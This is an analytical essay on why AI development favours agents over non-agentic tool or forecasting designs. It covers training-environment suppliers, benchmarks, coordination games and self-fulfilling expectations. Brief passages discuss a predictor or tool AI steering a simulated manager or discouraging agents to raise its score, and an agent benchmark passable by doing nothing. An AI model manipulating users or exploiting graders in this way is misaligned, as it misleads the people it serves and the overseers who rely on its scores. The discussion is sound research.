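Investors are paying for part of this expansion. Deeptune raised $43 million in March (Fortune, 2026). Bespoke Labs, which simulates whole companies with their code, email and support tickets, told Axios (2026) in July that it had raised $40 million over two rounds. In October, Plato raised $16 million to build simulated jobs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). With Halluminate's $30 million, these raises total $129 million. Bespoke's investors include people who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*), so some of the money comes from people who know what the largest customers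 want.

The simulations have become elaborate. According to a summary by the radio station WOWO, The Atlantic in December 2026 described Cirrus Sleep, an imaginary pillow manufacturer created by the data company Turing. The fictional company has financial records, performance reviews, workplace disputes and office gossip. Another simulation contains a wrongful-death lawsuit with more than 100 invented documents.

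### How shared tools make the next agent cheaper

A company that starts building an agent now can hire suppliers that gained their experience on work earlier customers paid for. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling training environments in January 2026. They believe that Anthropic was working with over a dozen of them and wanted many competing suppliers so that prices would fall. Environments are complementary goods in Arthur's sense, and their supply grows as more developers build agents.

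Developers can also reuse environments. Kourabi and Patel report that developers buy a copy of a website once, train several generations of models on it, and feed records of earlier attempts back into training. The skills agents learn may also carry over to other tasks. *EnterpriseGym Corecraft* (2026) reports that training agents in a simulated customer-support organization, with 23 tools and over 2,500 records and other items, improved their abilities beyond the tasks in the training data. Surge AI built that environment and sells such data, so independent confirmation would help.

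Companies whose products agents use have also begun to help. Barber and Denain list partnerships between Anthropic and Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and between OpenAI and the commerce companies Shopify and Stripe. They don't know the terms, but think these partners often help create environments or tasks. Other companies resist agents. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocked most agents from its site. A tool AI that recommends a product and leaves the purchase to the user would avoid some of these disputes.

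Common interfaces also save money by reducing the number of connectors that developers have to build. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a standard way for AI systems to connect to other software. The owner of a program sets up an MCP server, which lists the functions that an AI system may use, carries out the system's requests and returns the results. Without a standard, connecting five agents to 40 programs could take 200 separate connectors (5 × 40). With a standard, each agent and each program needs only one connection, for a total of 45. Adding a sixth agent then takes one more connection instead of 40.

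The same standard helps with training. Kourabi and Patel describe how the company HUD packages a program, such as a browser or spreadsheet, with an MCP server. When the agent sends a command to click at a certain position, the server performs the click and returns the result. HUD can run many copies at once. Agent frameworks save further work, because a developer that already has one can often connect it to a new environment. Scale AI, for example, lets customers run its environments with their own frameworks.

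Some of this investment loses its value quickly, though. Wu estimates that the complexity of Halluminate's environments must roughly double every six to eight months to keep challenging the best models, which would mean an eight- to sixteenfold increase over two years. The leaders would have to keep buying new environments, while a latecomer could train on older, easier tasks. Wu sells environments, so he may overstate how quickly old ones become too easy, but developers have an independent reason to retire a task once a model nearly always passes it.

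### What could a non-agentic design reuse?

Some of this training already improves systems that only answer questions, so not all of the gains are specific to agents. Kourabi and Patel write that OpenAI built its leading models from o1 to GPT-5 on the same foundation model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came from post-training. o1 was trained on mathematics and programming problems with answers that a computer could check, according to Barber and Denain, and most mathematics problems need no simulated software. But one founder told Barber and Denain that practice in mathematics transfers less well to other abilities, and spending has been shifting toward office work.

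Developers could also use a grader built for agents to train a system that never acts. Suppose a developer has records of 64 attempts at the pivot-table task. The developer could show a predictor the first half of each record and train it to estimate how likely the attempt is to succeed, using the grader's result for the finished table as the correct answer.

The developer could score these forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. If attempts of a certain kind succeed 25% of the time, a forecast of 25% has an expected score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or about 0.19, while an overconfident forecast of 90% has an expected score of about 0.61. The true probability always gives the best expected score, so this method rewards calibration, which means that events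 given a 25% chance happen about a quarter of the time.

These forecasts could be checked within minutes or hours, unlike forecasts about drug trials. The predictor also has no way to raise its score by changing the spreadsheet or the grader.

However, the developer must hide the forecast from the agent. If the agent gave up whenever it saw a low probability, the predictor could improve its score by discouraging agents, so training would reward it for the effects of its answers. A similar problem arises if a developer trains a tool AI with simulated users. Suppose the tool offers three plans, a simulated manager chooses one, and the grader checks how the work turns out. The tool would then score higher by steering the manager toward whichever plan scored best. Grading only the tool's forecast for the chosen plan would weaken that incentive, but the tool could still gain by steering the manager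 toward a plan whose result was easy to predict. The developer could prevent this by having the manager choose without seeing the forecasts.

None of the examples that Barber and Denain describe rewards calibrated forecasts. Their list isn't exhaustive, so such environments may exist, and adding a forecasting grader should cost much less than rebuilding the software. As a rough example, a developer might pay $300,000 for a copy of a complex product and $1,000 for each of 300 tasks. An agent that attempts each task 64 times would produce 19,200 records. At Erdil and colleagues' higher estimate of $480 per task, those attempts would add $144,000, bringing the total to $744,000. That is a small sum for a large developer, and a well-funded nonprofit could probably afford it.

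It's less clear how much of what a predictor learned from this would be useful elsewhere. A system that forecasts whether an agent will finish a pivot table may learn a lot about agents and spreadsheets but nothing about lung disease. Real experiments would be better for that. Kourabi and Patel describe Periodic Labs, a start-up building a laboratory where the results of physical experiments can provide rewards for an AI scientist. A non-agentic predictor could train on the same measurements by forecasting each result before the experiment. The data would cost more, since a single biology experiment can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, but agent developers would have to pay for it too.

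Action interfaces are much less reusable. A design that takes no actions has little use for software that clicks buttons, sends messages or updates customer records, or for training in doing these things well. It can still use the parts of an interface that only supply information. For example, a company can use MCP to extract figures from financial filings, and an ordinary program could fetch the same figures for a predictor. But investment in making long sequences of actions reliable mostly benefits agents, and interviewees expected longer tasks to become more important.

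### Does the advantage spread?

Suppliers could sell the same environment to everyone, which would stop any single developer from gaining a lasting lead. Many don't, possibly because exclusive contracts are more profitable. If exclusive access costs five times as much, a supplier needs six ordinary customers to earn more than from one exclusive contract. Kourabi and Patel found that almost all the suppliers were small companies with at most three customers, and that most sold closed environments under exclusive contracts. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers had begun to build substantially more environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities secret.

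Open alternatives include the environments published by the start-up Prime Intellect, which also runs a hub where others can share theirs. OSGym is a freely available system for training agents that operate computers. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2025), that it should make such work easier for academics and start-ups.

Automation could lower costs further. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a project that makes programming tasks from public records of 450,000 proposed code changes. Software filters the records, and a language model works out how to install each program. The software then runs the program's tests with and without the change. It keeps a task only if at least one test fails without the change, all the failing tests pass with it, and nothing else breaks. This leaves 21,336 tasks, or about one for every 21 proposed changes. That many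 custom-made tasks, at $200 to $2,000 each, would cost roughly $4 million to $43 million. DeepSeek used 24,667 programming tasks taken from GitHub to train its V3.2 model, so automatically collected tasks have uses beyond academic experiments.

Automation hasn't clearly replaced careful work by hand. Erdil and colleagues argue that cheap generated tasks are less varied and give weaker training signals. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain about the many useless environments built around faulty, AI-written copies of websites. But Inc. Russia reports that Patronus AI builds its simulations without human involvement and sells to nearly all the leading laboratories. If all three accounts are right, automation may work well where software can check the result, as in programming, and less well where a good answer depends on an expert's judgement.

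Cheaper environments would help a small agent start-up catch up with Anthropic, but they could also widen agents' lead over non-agentic designs, because each new agent developer would attract more suppliers and connected software. Non-agentic designs would benefit if environment builders made the underlying records as easy to obtain as the finished tasks. SWE-rebench, for instance, excludes code changes that a project's owners never accepted. Those records could train a predictor to estimate whether the owners will accept a change, even though they can't teach an agent to pass a test.

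## Do agent benchmarks steer research toward agents?

Benchmarks could add to agents' lead by defining what counts as success. Researchers report benchmark scores in papers, and companies report them when they launch products, so developers train their models to score higher. The benchmarks' tasks, or others like them, then become training material, which adds to the market in training tasks. If the most closely watched benchmarks test agents, a design that can't take the tests will attract little work, however useful it might be.

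SWE-bench, a popular benchmark for coding agents, consists of 2,294 problems that people reported in real software projects. A system succeeds if it changes the code so that the program passes a set of tests. A tool that helped a programmer find the fault sooner would score nothing, because no programmer takes part.

Companies help decide which benchmarks matter by choosing what to report. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) lists the benchmarks that appeared in at least two of five recent release reports, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, to identify those that developers take most seriously. Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Than the Task*, write that developers can then "hill-climb" on a benchmark by repeatedly making changes and keeping those that raise the score. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Humans are Missing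 from AI Coding Agent Research*, describe projects such as SWE-smith and R2E-Gym, which automatically produce coding environments so that developers can train agents on many more tasks.

Tests have redirected AI research before. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) recounts how chess led researchers in the 1960s to concentrate on searching through long sequences of possible moves, because that worked well in the game. From 1993 to 1998, the US government's standards institute spent over $6.5 million on a face-recognition challenge to draw researchers to a technology that the Department of Defense wanted. Demand for face recognition existed before the benchmark amplified it, and the same may be true of agents.

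### The benchmark lottery

In *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), Dehghani, Tay and colleagues argue that a method can seem superior because it happens to suit the popular tests, much as Hooker argued that an idea can win because it happens to suit the available hardware. They reanalysed the scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks that ranks models by their average score. When they ranked the models on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks, six different models came first in at least one set.

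They found the same problem in a suite that tests how well models handle long inputs. The model with the best overall score didn't come first on any of the five tasks they compared, and leaving out either of two tasks put a different model first overall.

These models were mostly variations on similar designs. The choice of tasks matters far more when one system can't attempt some of them. Suppose an agent scores 60 on tasks that require action and 50 on forecasting, while a non-agentic predictor scores 0 and 80. If half the tasks require action, the agent has the higher average, 55 to 40, but if only a quarter do, the predictor leads 60 to 52.5. The two tie when a third of the tasks require action.

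The agent's win can still be fair. If customers need action in half their work, the first suite measures what they want. The lottery gives agents an accumulated advantage only if the tests require action more often than people need it, or if testers could have tested the predictor together with a person who acts on its forecasts but chose not to.

An early choice of tests can also be hard to undo. Dehghani and colleagues point out that reviewers ask for results on familiar benchmarks, where a new approach must compete with methods that others have spent years tuning. They checked the papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and all used GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE. Seven of its eight tasks involve comparing pieces of text, which favours transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

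*Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) describes a self-fulfilling loop in which benchmarks discourage work on some types of model, and those models later score badly because few people worked on them. Its example is Bayesian models, which represent uncertainty with probabilities. Nobody knows whether these could match neural networks on the same problems after equal investment. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Koch and Peterson partly blame narrow benchmarks for the rapid decline of several older methods after about 2014. Another reason for the decline is that deep learning was very good at many of the tasks.

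### Which work do agent benchmarks cover?

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (March 2026), Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the American labour market. They used O\*NET, a US government database of 1,016 occupations and the activities each involves. They sampled each large benchmark in small batches until new batches added few new kinds of work, which left 10,288 tasks. A language model then matched each task to the relevant fields of work and skills.

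The tasks were overwhelmingly in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Other fields had few tasks even though people do most of their work on computers:

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of mapped examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

Two people checked the model's labels on 90 examples and agreed with about 90% of them. Errors in a tenth of the labels could greatly change a figure as small as 1.4%, but they are unlikely to explain why programming dominates. The sampling is a bigger limitation. One benchmark with 16,833 tasks and another with 643 each contributed 300, so the percentages don't reflect how many tasks each benchmark contains or how much attention developers pay to it. Employment is also an imperfect standard because, as the researchers acknowledge, an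 agent that can program may be able to do many other jobs by writing software.

They attribute the imbalance mainly to "methodological convenience", because programming tasks are easy to describe and software can check the answers. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain a preference for agents, because a forecast is even easier to grade once the event has happened.

More importantly, the study included only benchmarks that require a system to observe and act in an environment such as a web browser. It therefore shows that agent research is skewed toward some kinds of work, but not whether researchers have neglected non-agentic designs.

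Agent benchmarks can also give misleading scores. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) examined ten and found that seven didn't reliably check whether the agent had succeeded. In one simulation of airline customer service, 38% of the tasks were deliberately impossible, and an agent could pass them all by doing nothing, because leaving the records unchanged counted as success. Errors can also make agents look worse, as when changes to real websites broke part of another benchmark and lowered one agent's score there by 28 percentage points.

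### Leaving people out of the test

The computer scientist Zora Wang, who led the study of 43 benchmarks, also led the position paper on coding agents. It argues that researchers are fixated on whether an agent can finish a task alone, and have paid too little attention to how well programmers can direct and check it. Wang, Yang and colleagues propose four other measures:

| Measure | What testers would compare |
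|---|---|
| Task alignment | What the user meant, and what the agent understood |
| Steerability | The change the user asked for partway through, and what the agent then did |
| Verifiability | The user's judgement of the result, and the correct judgement |
| Adaptability | Performance after several sessions, and performance at the start |

These measures could reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent solves 80 of 100 problems, but its changes are so long that users can judge them no better than chance. Users would then accept about 40 good changes and 10 bad ones. Another agent solves only 70, but its changes are short and users judge 95% of them correctly, so they would accept about 67 good changes and one or two bad ones. SWE-bench would rank the first agent higher, although the second is more useful to anyone who reviews the work.

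There is some evidence that this problem occurs in practice. On a checked subset of SWE-bench, agents consistently wrote longer changes than the reference solutions. The paper also cites a survey in which 84% of developers used AI coding tools and nearly half of those users didn't trust the output.

Wang, Yang and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that AI will soon take over coding. They reply that people will still have to specify what they want and evaluate the results. The second is that studies with human users are expensive. They agree, but suggest using simulated users and data from real products. The third is that researchers should improve capability first and leave interaction to product designers. They answer that models won't become better collaborators unless developers train them to collaborate, and note that training on human preferences helped turn GPT-3 into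 ChatGPT.

The third reply is the most persuasive, since it matches what happened when Cursor changed Composer's reward. The second is less secure because, as Barres and colleagues note, researchers don't yet know whether simulated people are valid substitutes for real ones. The paper also doesn't measure how much the focus on autonomy has reduced usefulness.

It also calls for better agents, not for non-agentic designs. Still, a tool AI would have a fairer chance on such tests than on SWE-bench, because a person would be part of the system being tested. These tests remain uncommon. Barres and colleagues checked 522 prominent benchmarks for six features of work in organisations, such as needing someone else's approval or information. Only 118, or 23%, claimed to include any, and work with colleagues was almost absent. Two of the four researchers work for Mercor, which supplies tasks and could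 profit from demand for new kinds of test.

### JobBench and the help workers want

In *JobBench*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to base a benchmark on what workers want AI to do. They began with a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated, from 1 to 5, how much they wanted AI to take over each duty in their job. They selected 35 occupations with an average rating above 3 and high total wages, and built 130 tasks around duties that workers wanted to hand over.

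Reporters, for example, most wanted help checking facts against source material. In GDPval, an earlier benchmark based on the economic value of work, an AI has to edit an article from sources someone has already assembled. In the JobBench task, it has to compare several years of water-quality data with official guidance and identify the communities at risk. Graders use an average of 35.6 yes-or-no criteria per task, arranged in chains, and give credit for a chain only if the agent meets every criterion in it.

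GPT-5.4 scored 38.9 on the harder half of JobBench's tasks, compared with 83.0 on GDPval. The best of 36 combinations of model and agent software scored 45.9 on JobBench using Claude Opus 4.7, though Anthropic has since released newer models. Agents that do well under one definition of useful work may therefore do much worse under another.

JobBench still tests agents working alone. Each one gets an hour and can't ask the worker anything. Workers in the survey had also said how they would like to collaborate with AI on each task, but Li and colleagues chose the tasks workers most wanted to delegate, so we can't use the benchmark to estimate how often those workers would have preferred a tool.

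Li and colleagues also counted research papers and start-ups for each occupation. Both were somewhat more common in occupations where agents scored badly, with correlations of −0.15 for papers and −0.34 for start-ups. With only 35 occupations, the correlation for papers is indistinguishable from zero and the one for start-ups is only just distinguishable. If anything, this suggests that agent researchers are drawn to unsolved problems rather than high scores.

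### Tests that a non-agentic design can take

Researchers who favour non-agentic designs have plenty of benchmarks to use. Several prominent ones require only answers. FrontierMath consists of very difficult mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of hard questions from specialists in many subjects. Wang's count of benchmark papers showed that about three quarters of new benchmarks in 2026 still test answers or finished pieces of work.

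But agents can take these tests too, and may do better by searching the web or running calculations. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* cites FrontierMath as an example of how to test agents' multi-step reasoning. The main attraction of Scientist AI is its lack of goals, and a high score doesn't show that a system has none.

Forecasting tests are closer to what Scientist AI is for. ForecastBench scores the probabilities that systems give for events that haven't happened yet, so a system can't have memorised the outcomes. The scoring also penalises false confidence, unlike an exam that only counts correct answers. Suppose one system answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly but assigns 99% probability to every answer, while another answers 75% correctly and assigns 75%. The first would do better on the exam, but the second has the better Brier score (0.188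 against 0.196, where lower is better). A developer who trained toward that score would have reason to build the more honest system.

However, ForecastBench measures only part of a non-agentic design's value. It doesn't measure whether people make better decisions with the forecasts, or whether the system would stay honest if its answers could influence events. A benchmark for tool AI would need to include the user, and one for Scientist AI would also need to test for hidden goals.

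Companies have also shifted their attention toward agents. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that developers evaluated their leading mid-2026 models mainly on agentic, long and economically valuable tasks, not on answering fixed questions. Answer-only tests are plentiful, so whether benchmarks steer research toward agents depends on which tests companies feature at launch.

One reason for the shift is that models were already scoring near the top of the older tests. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a broad exam, in March 2023, and o1 reached 91.8% in December 2024. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern across tests of knowledge, while agentic tasks remained hard. Once every leading model scores about 90%, customers can't use the test to tell which is best, so developers would have needed new tests even if they had no preference for agents. The high scores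 explain why developers dropped the old exams, but not why they replaced them mainly with agent tests when harder questions were available.

Training for agent benchmarks doesn't seem to have made models worse at answering questions. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) compared 34 models' scores on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found a correlation of 0.72. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so the correlation doesn't prove that one skill helps the other. But it suggests that a non-agentic design built on the same foundation models would benefit from some of the progress.

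### Do benchmarks come before demand?

OpenAI wanted agents that could use a computer long before such agents worked. In 2017, it followed its Universe platform with World of Bits, a set of web tasks on which agents remained far behind people. According to The Decoder, the team behind ChatGPT's agent codenamed its computer-use work "World of Bits 2". Shunyu Yao argues in *The Second Half* that the early agents fell short because they lacked knowledge from language training. If he is right, a benchmark and a determined developer weren't enough to produce useful agents, and most of the growth in agents couldn't happen until foundation models improved.

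Companies began to market agents around the end of 2024, and most of the rise in Wang's count of agent benchmarks came after that, which also suggests that many benchmarks followed demand. But a few influential benchmarks can matter more than hundreds of minor ones, and SWE-bench came out before the marketing began. Benchmarks are therefore more likely to have sped up the turn to agents than to have started it.

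People may build a benchmark because they expect demand, so a rise in research after it appears doesn't prove that the benchmark caused the rise. A better test would compare two fields with similar demand, only one of which received a prominent agent benchmark. Suppose that papers on agents for accounting rise from 20 to 80 a year after a benchmark appears, while papers on agents for insurance rise from 20 to 50 without one. The benchmark would then account for roughly 30 of the 60 extra accounting papers. The comparison would be most convincing if the benchmark was built for a reason unrelated to demand, such as a researcher happening to have suitable records. Researchers could also check whether models improve more on a famous benchmark than on new tasks of the same kind, which would show that developers train toward the test. Neither comparison would be very expensive, but nobody seems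 to have made the first one for agents.

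## Can the expectation that agents will win make them win?

A technology can attract money before it works if enough people expect it to succeed. Developers might choose agents partly because they expect everyone else to choose them, and expect most suppliers, investors and trained staff to follow. If enough developers reason this way, agents get the extra investment and the expectation comes true. Agents would then have built up an advantage that began with the expectation, before they led in data, tools or users.

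*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1948), defines the term as a false belief that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. His example is an imaginary bank that is sound until a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. Some depositors rush to withdraw their money, the queue alarms the others, and the bank fails. Whoever started the rumour can then cite the failure as proof that it was true. Similarly, the agents' success doesn't prove that their early supporters judged the designs correctly, because their support may have contributed to that success.

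Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, sets two conditions for calling a belief self-fulfilling. A different belief would have led to a different outcome, and at least some of the people involved wrongly think that their belief simply reflected the facts. British drivers keep left because they expect others to, but they know this, so their habit is a convention rather than a self-fulfilling prophecy.

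Both could occur in AI. A developer who thinks agents are inherently better, when they are ahead only because so many people have worked on them, fits Biggs's definition. A developer who would rather build a tool but builds agents because others do is following a convention. Good evidence for non-agentic designs might change the first developer's mind, but the second would also need to know that other developers were about to switch.

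### How promises attract investment

The sociologists Brown and Michael argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003) that promises about a new technology matter most before it reaches the market, when nobody can demonstrate its value but the research still needs funding. People use these promises to raise money, coordinate their work and manage uncertainty, but many are never fulfilled. Brown and Michael's main case is the transplanting of animal organs into people, which promised a convenient supply of organs but risked patients rejecting the tissue or catching animal diseases.

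They also describe a bias in which people tend to credit or blame a technology's own properties for its success or failure and forget the other circumstances that affected the outcome. Someone explaining the rise of agents in 2026 may therefore overrate their intrinsic advantage and take the scarcity of non-agentic products as a sign that the idea was poor.

Moore's law is the usual example of a forecast that coordinated investment. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for at least ten years. In 1975 he revised this to a doubling about every two years. Over a decade, the first rate multiplies the number of components by 1,024 and the second by 32.

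Mollick (2006) argues that Moore's law seemed accurate partly because people kept revising it as the industry changed. Moore also knew about chips that weren't yet on sale, which made forecasting easier. He later said he didn't think anybody was planning their business around the law in 1975, so it probably did little to cause the rapid progress of its first decade.

It became influential later, when companies began to build their production schedules around the trend. Intel could keep up only if other companies developed the necessary materials and manufacturing equipment in time. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law heavily and set up national and international roadmaps for the industry. With a common timetable, a company developing a more precise machine could expect suitable materials to be ready at the same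 time. In *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, Paul van Gerven quotes Moore as saying that the law became "something that almost drove the semiconductor industry".

People still disagree about how much the forecast contributed to the trend. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian David Brock thinks the industry's leading institutions in effect agreed to maintain the trend because it helped them coordinate, while the writer Kevin Kelly thinks the trend came from the materials themselves. Mollick also considers foreign competition critical, and it would have pushed companies to improve their chips anyway. Even if Brock is right, these companies already wanted denser chips. Moore's law is good evidence that a shared expectation can speed up a technology, but much weaker evidence that it can make an inferior design beat a better one.

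### A coordination game

A simple game shows when the expectation that agents will win could make them win. Many teams must each choose between agents and a non-agentic design, and each expects a share p of the teams to choose agents. A team then expects to get a + c·p from choosing agents and b + c·(1 − p) from choosing the non-agentic design. Here a and b are what the two designs are worth on their own merits, and c is the extra benefit a team would get if every team chose the same design. That benefit might come from more suppliers, experienced staff and investors willing to fund the next round.

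A team chooses agents when

a + c·p > b + c·(1 − p), or, rearranged, p > 1/2 + (b − a) / (2c).

Suppose that a is 8, b is 10 and c is 10. The non-agentic design is better by 2, and the threshold is 1/2 + 2/20, or 60%:

| Expected share choosing agents | Payoff from agents | Payoff from the non-agentic design |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 20 |
| 50% | 13 | 15 |
| 60% | 14 | 14 |
| 70% | 15 | 13 |
| 100% | 18 | 10 |

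If every team expects more than 60% of teams to choose agents, they all choose agents and each gets 18. They would each have got 20 if they had all chosen the other design, but a team that switches alone drops to 10. The worse design can win without any head start because teams act on what they expect others to choose. In Arthur's model, adopters act on how many people have already chosen each technology.

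Expectations can't decide the outcome if the difference in merit is larger than c. If the non-agentic design were better by 12, the threshold would be 110%, and teams would choose that design even if each expected all the others to choose agents. If agents were better by 12, the threshold would be below zero, and every team would choose agents whatever it expected. Expectations can also make the non-agentic design win when it is worse. If agents were better by 2, the threshold would be 40%, and teams that expected fewer than 40% to choose agents would all choose the non-agentic design. Showing that expectations matter therefore doesn't show which design is better.

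Teams have different needs, so suppose that the non-agentic design's advantage, b − a, ranges evenly from −3 to 7. The average is still 2, but 30% of teams would do better with agents on merit alone. By the same rule, a team chooses agents if its b − a is less than c·(2p − 1). If everyone believes a forecast that 75% will choose agents, this cutoff is 5, and 80% of teams choose them. If teams then expect 80%, the actual share rises to 90%, and after that to 100%. A forecast of 65% leads instead to 60%, then 50%, then 30%, then none. Both forecasts were inaccurate, but the person who said 75% would look cautious in hindsight because the share ended up higher.

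Expectations matter less when needs vary more. If b − a ranges from −18 to 22, the share moves toward 40% whatever the first forecast was, so both designs survive.

The result for AI depends on the size of c, which nobody has measured. It includes environments and connectors that only agents can use, but not improvements to foundation models that help both designs equally. It is probably larger for a start-up, which needs other investors to fund its later rounds, than for Google, which can pay for its own research. The game leaves out companies that build both designs, and any team large enough to get others to follow by committing first, as Intel did with its roadmaps.

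### Have expectations moved money and researchers?

Technology companies have encouraged people to expect agents. In 2024 Google said its new Gemini 2.0 model was built for the "new agentic era", and in 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described agents joining the workforce as virtual employees, according to Timaite and Castelle's *Agents without Agency*. Investors made similar predictions, such as Prosus's forecast of funding for agentic AI.

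These statements are poor evidence of what drove investment. Google and OpenAI sell agents, so their executives were partly advertising and partly announcing their own plans. Such announcements can still affect other people's choices. A supplier that hears OpenAI is committed to agents has a reason to build training environments even if it has no opinion about which design is better.

Bengio's explanation relies more on demand. *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he said at the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that companies were pouring resources into agents because "that's where they can make the fast buck". He also called the pressure to automate work and cut costs "irresistible". If he is right, companies would choose agents whatever they expected their rivals to do. In the game's terms, *a* is high for the companies, even if agents are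 worse for society.

He also described a motive that does depend on rivals. After talking to leaders at the major laboratories, he told Goldman that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good with AI. A company that thinks this way will build more powerful systems if it expects others to, even if it would prefer everyone to slow down. This evidence is second-hand and comes from someone promoting a different approach. A frontier system also need not be an agent, but since the leading companies are building agents, a company that wants to keep up with them will probably build agents too.

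Most of the rise in Wang's count of agent benchmarks came after companies began to market agents, but models were also getting better at long tasks during those years. Researchers may have started working on agents because of the marketing, the better models or both. A case in which expectations changed suddenly but capabilities didn't would be better evidence.

### General AI as a goal, and agency as a trend

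A shared goal can coordinate researchers much as a forecast does. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the field's main goal should not be artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking. One of their six objections concerns the "goal lottery", in which luck or incentives lead people to adopt a goal without good scientific, engineering or social reasons. They compare this with the decades in which researchers neglected deep learning while industry funded symbolic programs.

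They criticise OpenAI for defining AGI by whether it can outperform people at "most economically valuable work". They also cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Both definitions favour systems that do paid work themselves. The first also requires systems to be highly autonomous, which excludes tool AI however much it helps people.

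Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend pursuing many specific goals and spreading computing power more evenly among them. They argue against keeping AGI as a goal and defining it better. In their view, people want AGI because it offers the field a single goal, which conflicts with pursuing several, and the term has become too tied up with hype. This is a reasonable case for variety, but they don't measure how much research the AGI goal has redirected. General AI also needn't be agentic, since a system that could predict and explain almost anything without having goals would be general in an important sense.

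Timaite and Castelle criticise the related claim that AI is becoming more agentic. They examined how AI researchers have defined agents since the mid-1990s and found that most treat agency as a property of an individual system. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is instead a status people give one another, which includes having to answer for one's actions. On this view, a model doesn't contain an amount of agency that could increase. They add that companies benefit from the claim because it lets them shift blame for failures onto the "agent".

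The critique is useful because "AI is becoming more agentic" sounds like a natural trend, when developers are choosing to give systems more tools and fewer stops for approval. Someone who misses this may see no point in funding anything else. But the critique doesn't rule out a measurable increase, since developers can count how many steps a system completes without help, whatever they call the result. Timaite and Castelle also predicted that 2025 would not be "the year of the AI agent", just as 2024 hadn't been. If the phrase means widespread use, coding agents did much better than they predicted, though nobody yet holds an agent to account as they would a person.

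Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, makes a similar argument about language. She objects to the historian Yuval Noah Harari's statement that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent", and says that the way people talk about AI influences how they design and regulate it. That is plausible, but she doesn't measure the effect, and Harari is a counterexample. By January 2026 he had joined the board of LawZero, the nonprofit developing Scientist AI. He evidently regarded agents as dangerous, and believing in their power didn't stop him from supporting an alternative.

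### Did safety researchers give up on oracles?

People worried about dangerous agents had the strongest reason to develop alternatives, but they may have neglected oracles because they expected agents to prevail. Karnofsky had already heard in 2012 that people would build agents anyway. By 2021 some safety researchers were using "agent" even for systems that couldn't act directly. That year Zachary Kenton and colleagues wrote a paper, discussed by Timaite and Castelle, about "language agents" that could only produce text. They had reason to be concerned, since text can deceive or manipulate people, but calling these systems agents suggests that agents had become the default picture of advanced AI.

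An individual researcher could sensibly make this choice even if it was bad for the field. Suppose a project on making agents safe is worth 10 if agents prevail, a project on oracles is worth 30 if oracles prevail, and each is worth nothing otherwise. A researcher who gives agents an 80% chance and oracles 20% values the first project at 8 and the second at 6, and so works on agents. A large funder should reason differently, because its money could change the odds. If funding oracles would raise their chance from 20% to 30%, the oracle project would be worth 9. A funder that treats the 80% as fixed would choose the agent project, and so help keep agents' chance that high.

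There isn't enough evidence to say whether funders made this mistake. Goldman lists LawZero's backers as including the Gates Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which grew out of Karnofsky's GiveWell. Their support came 13 years after Karnofsky's post on tool AI. The delay might reflect neglect, but funders also had technical reasons to hesitate. Armstrong and his co-authors had concluded that even a confined oracle would be hard to control, and others argued that tools would turn into agents. Before foundation models, there was also no obvious way to build a general-purpose oracle. Grant records and rejected proposals from those years would show which reasons mattered, especially whether anyone turned down a good project because agents seemed inevitable.

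### The agents that disappointed

The strongest evidence against a purely self-fulfilling account is that high expectations for agents have several times failed to make them succeed. In the 1990s, researchers and companies pursued software agents as personal assistants that would help people manage the amount of information on the new World Wide Web. OpenAI's Universe platform raised similar hopes in 2016. Neither effort led directly to a useful general-purpose agent.

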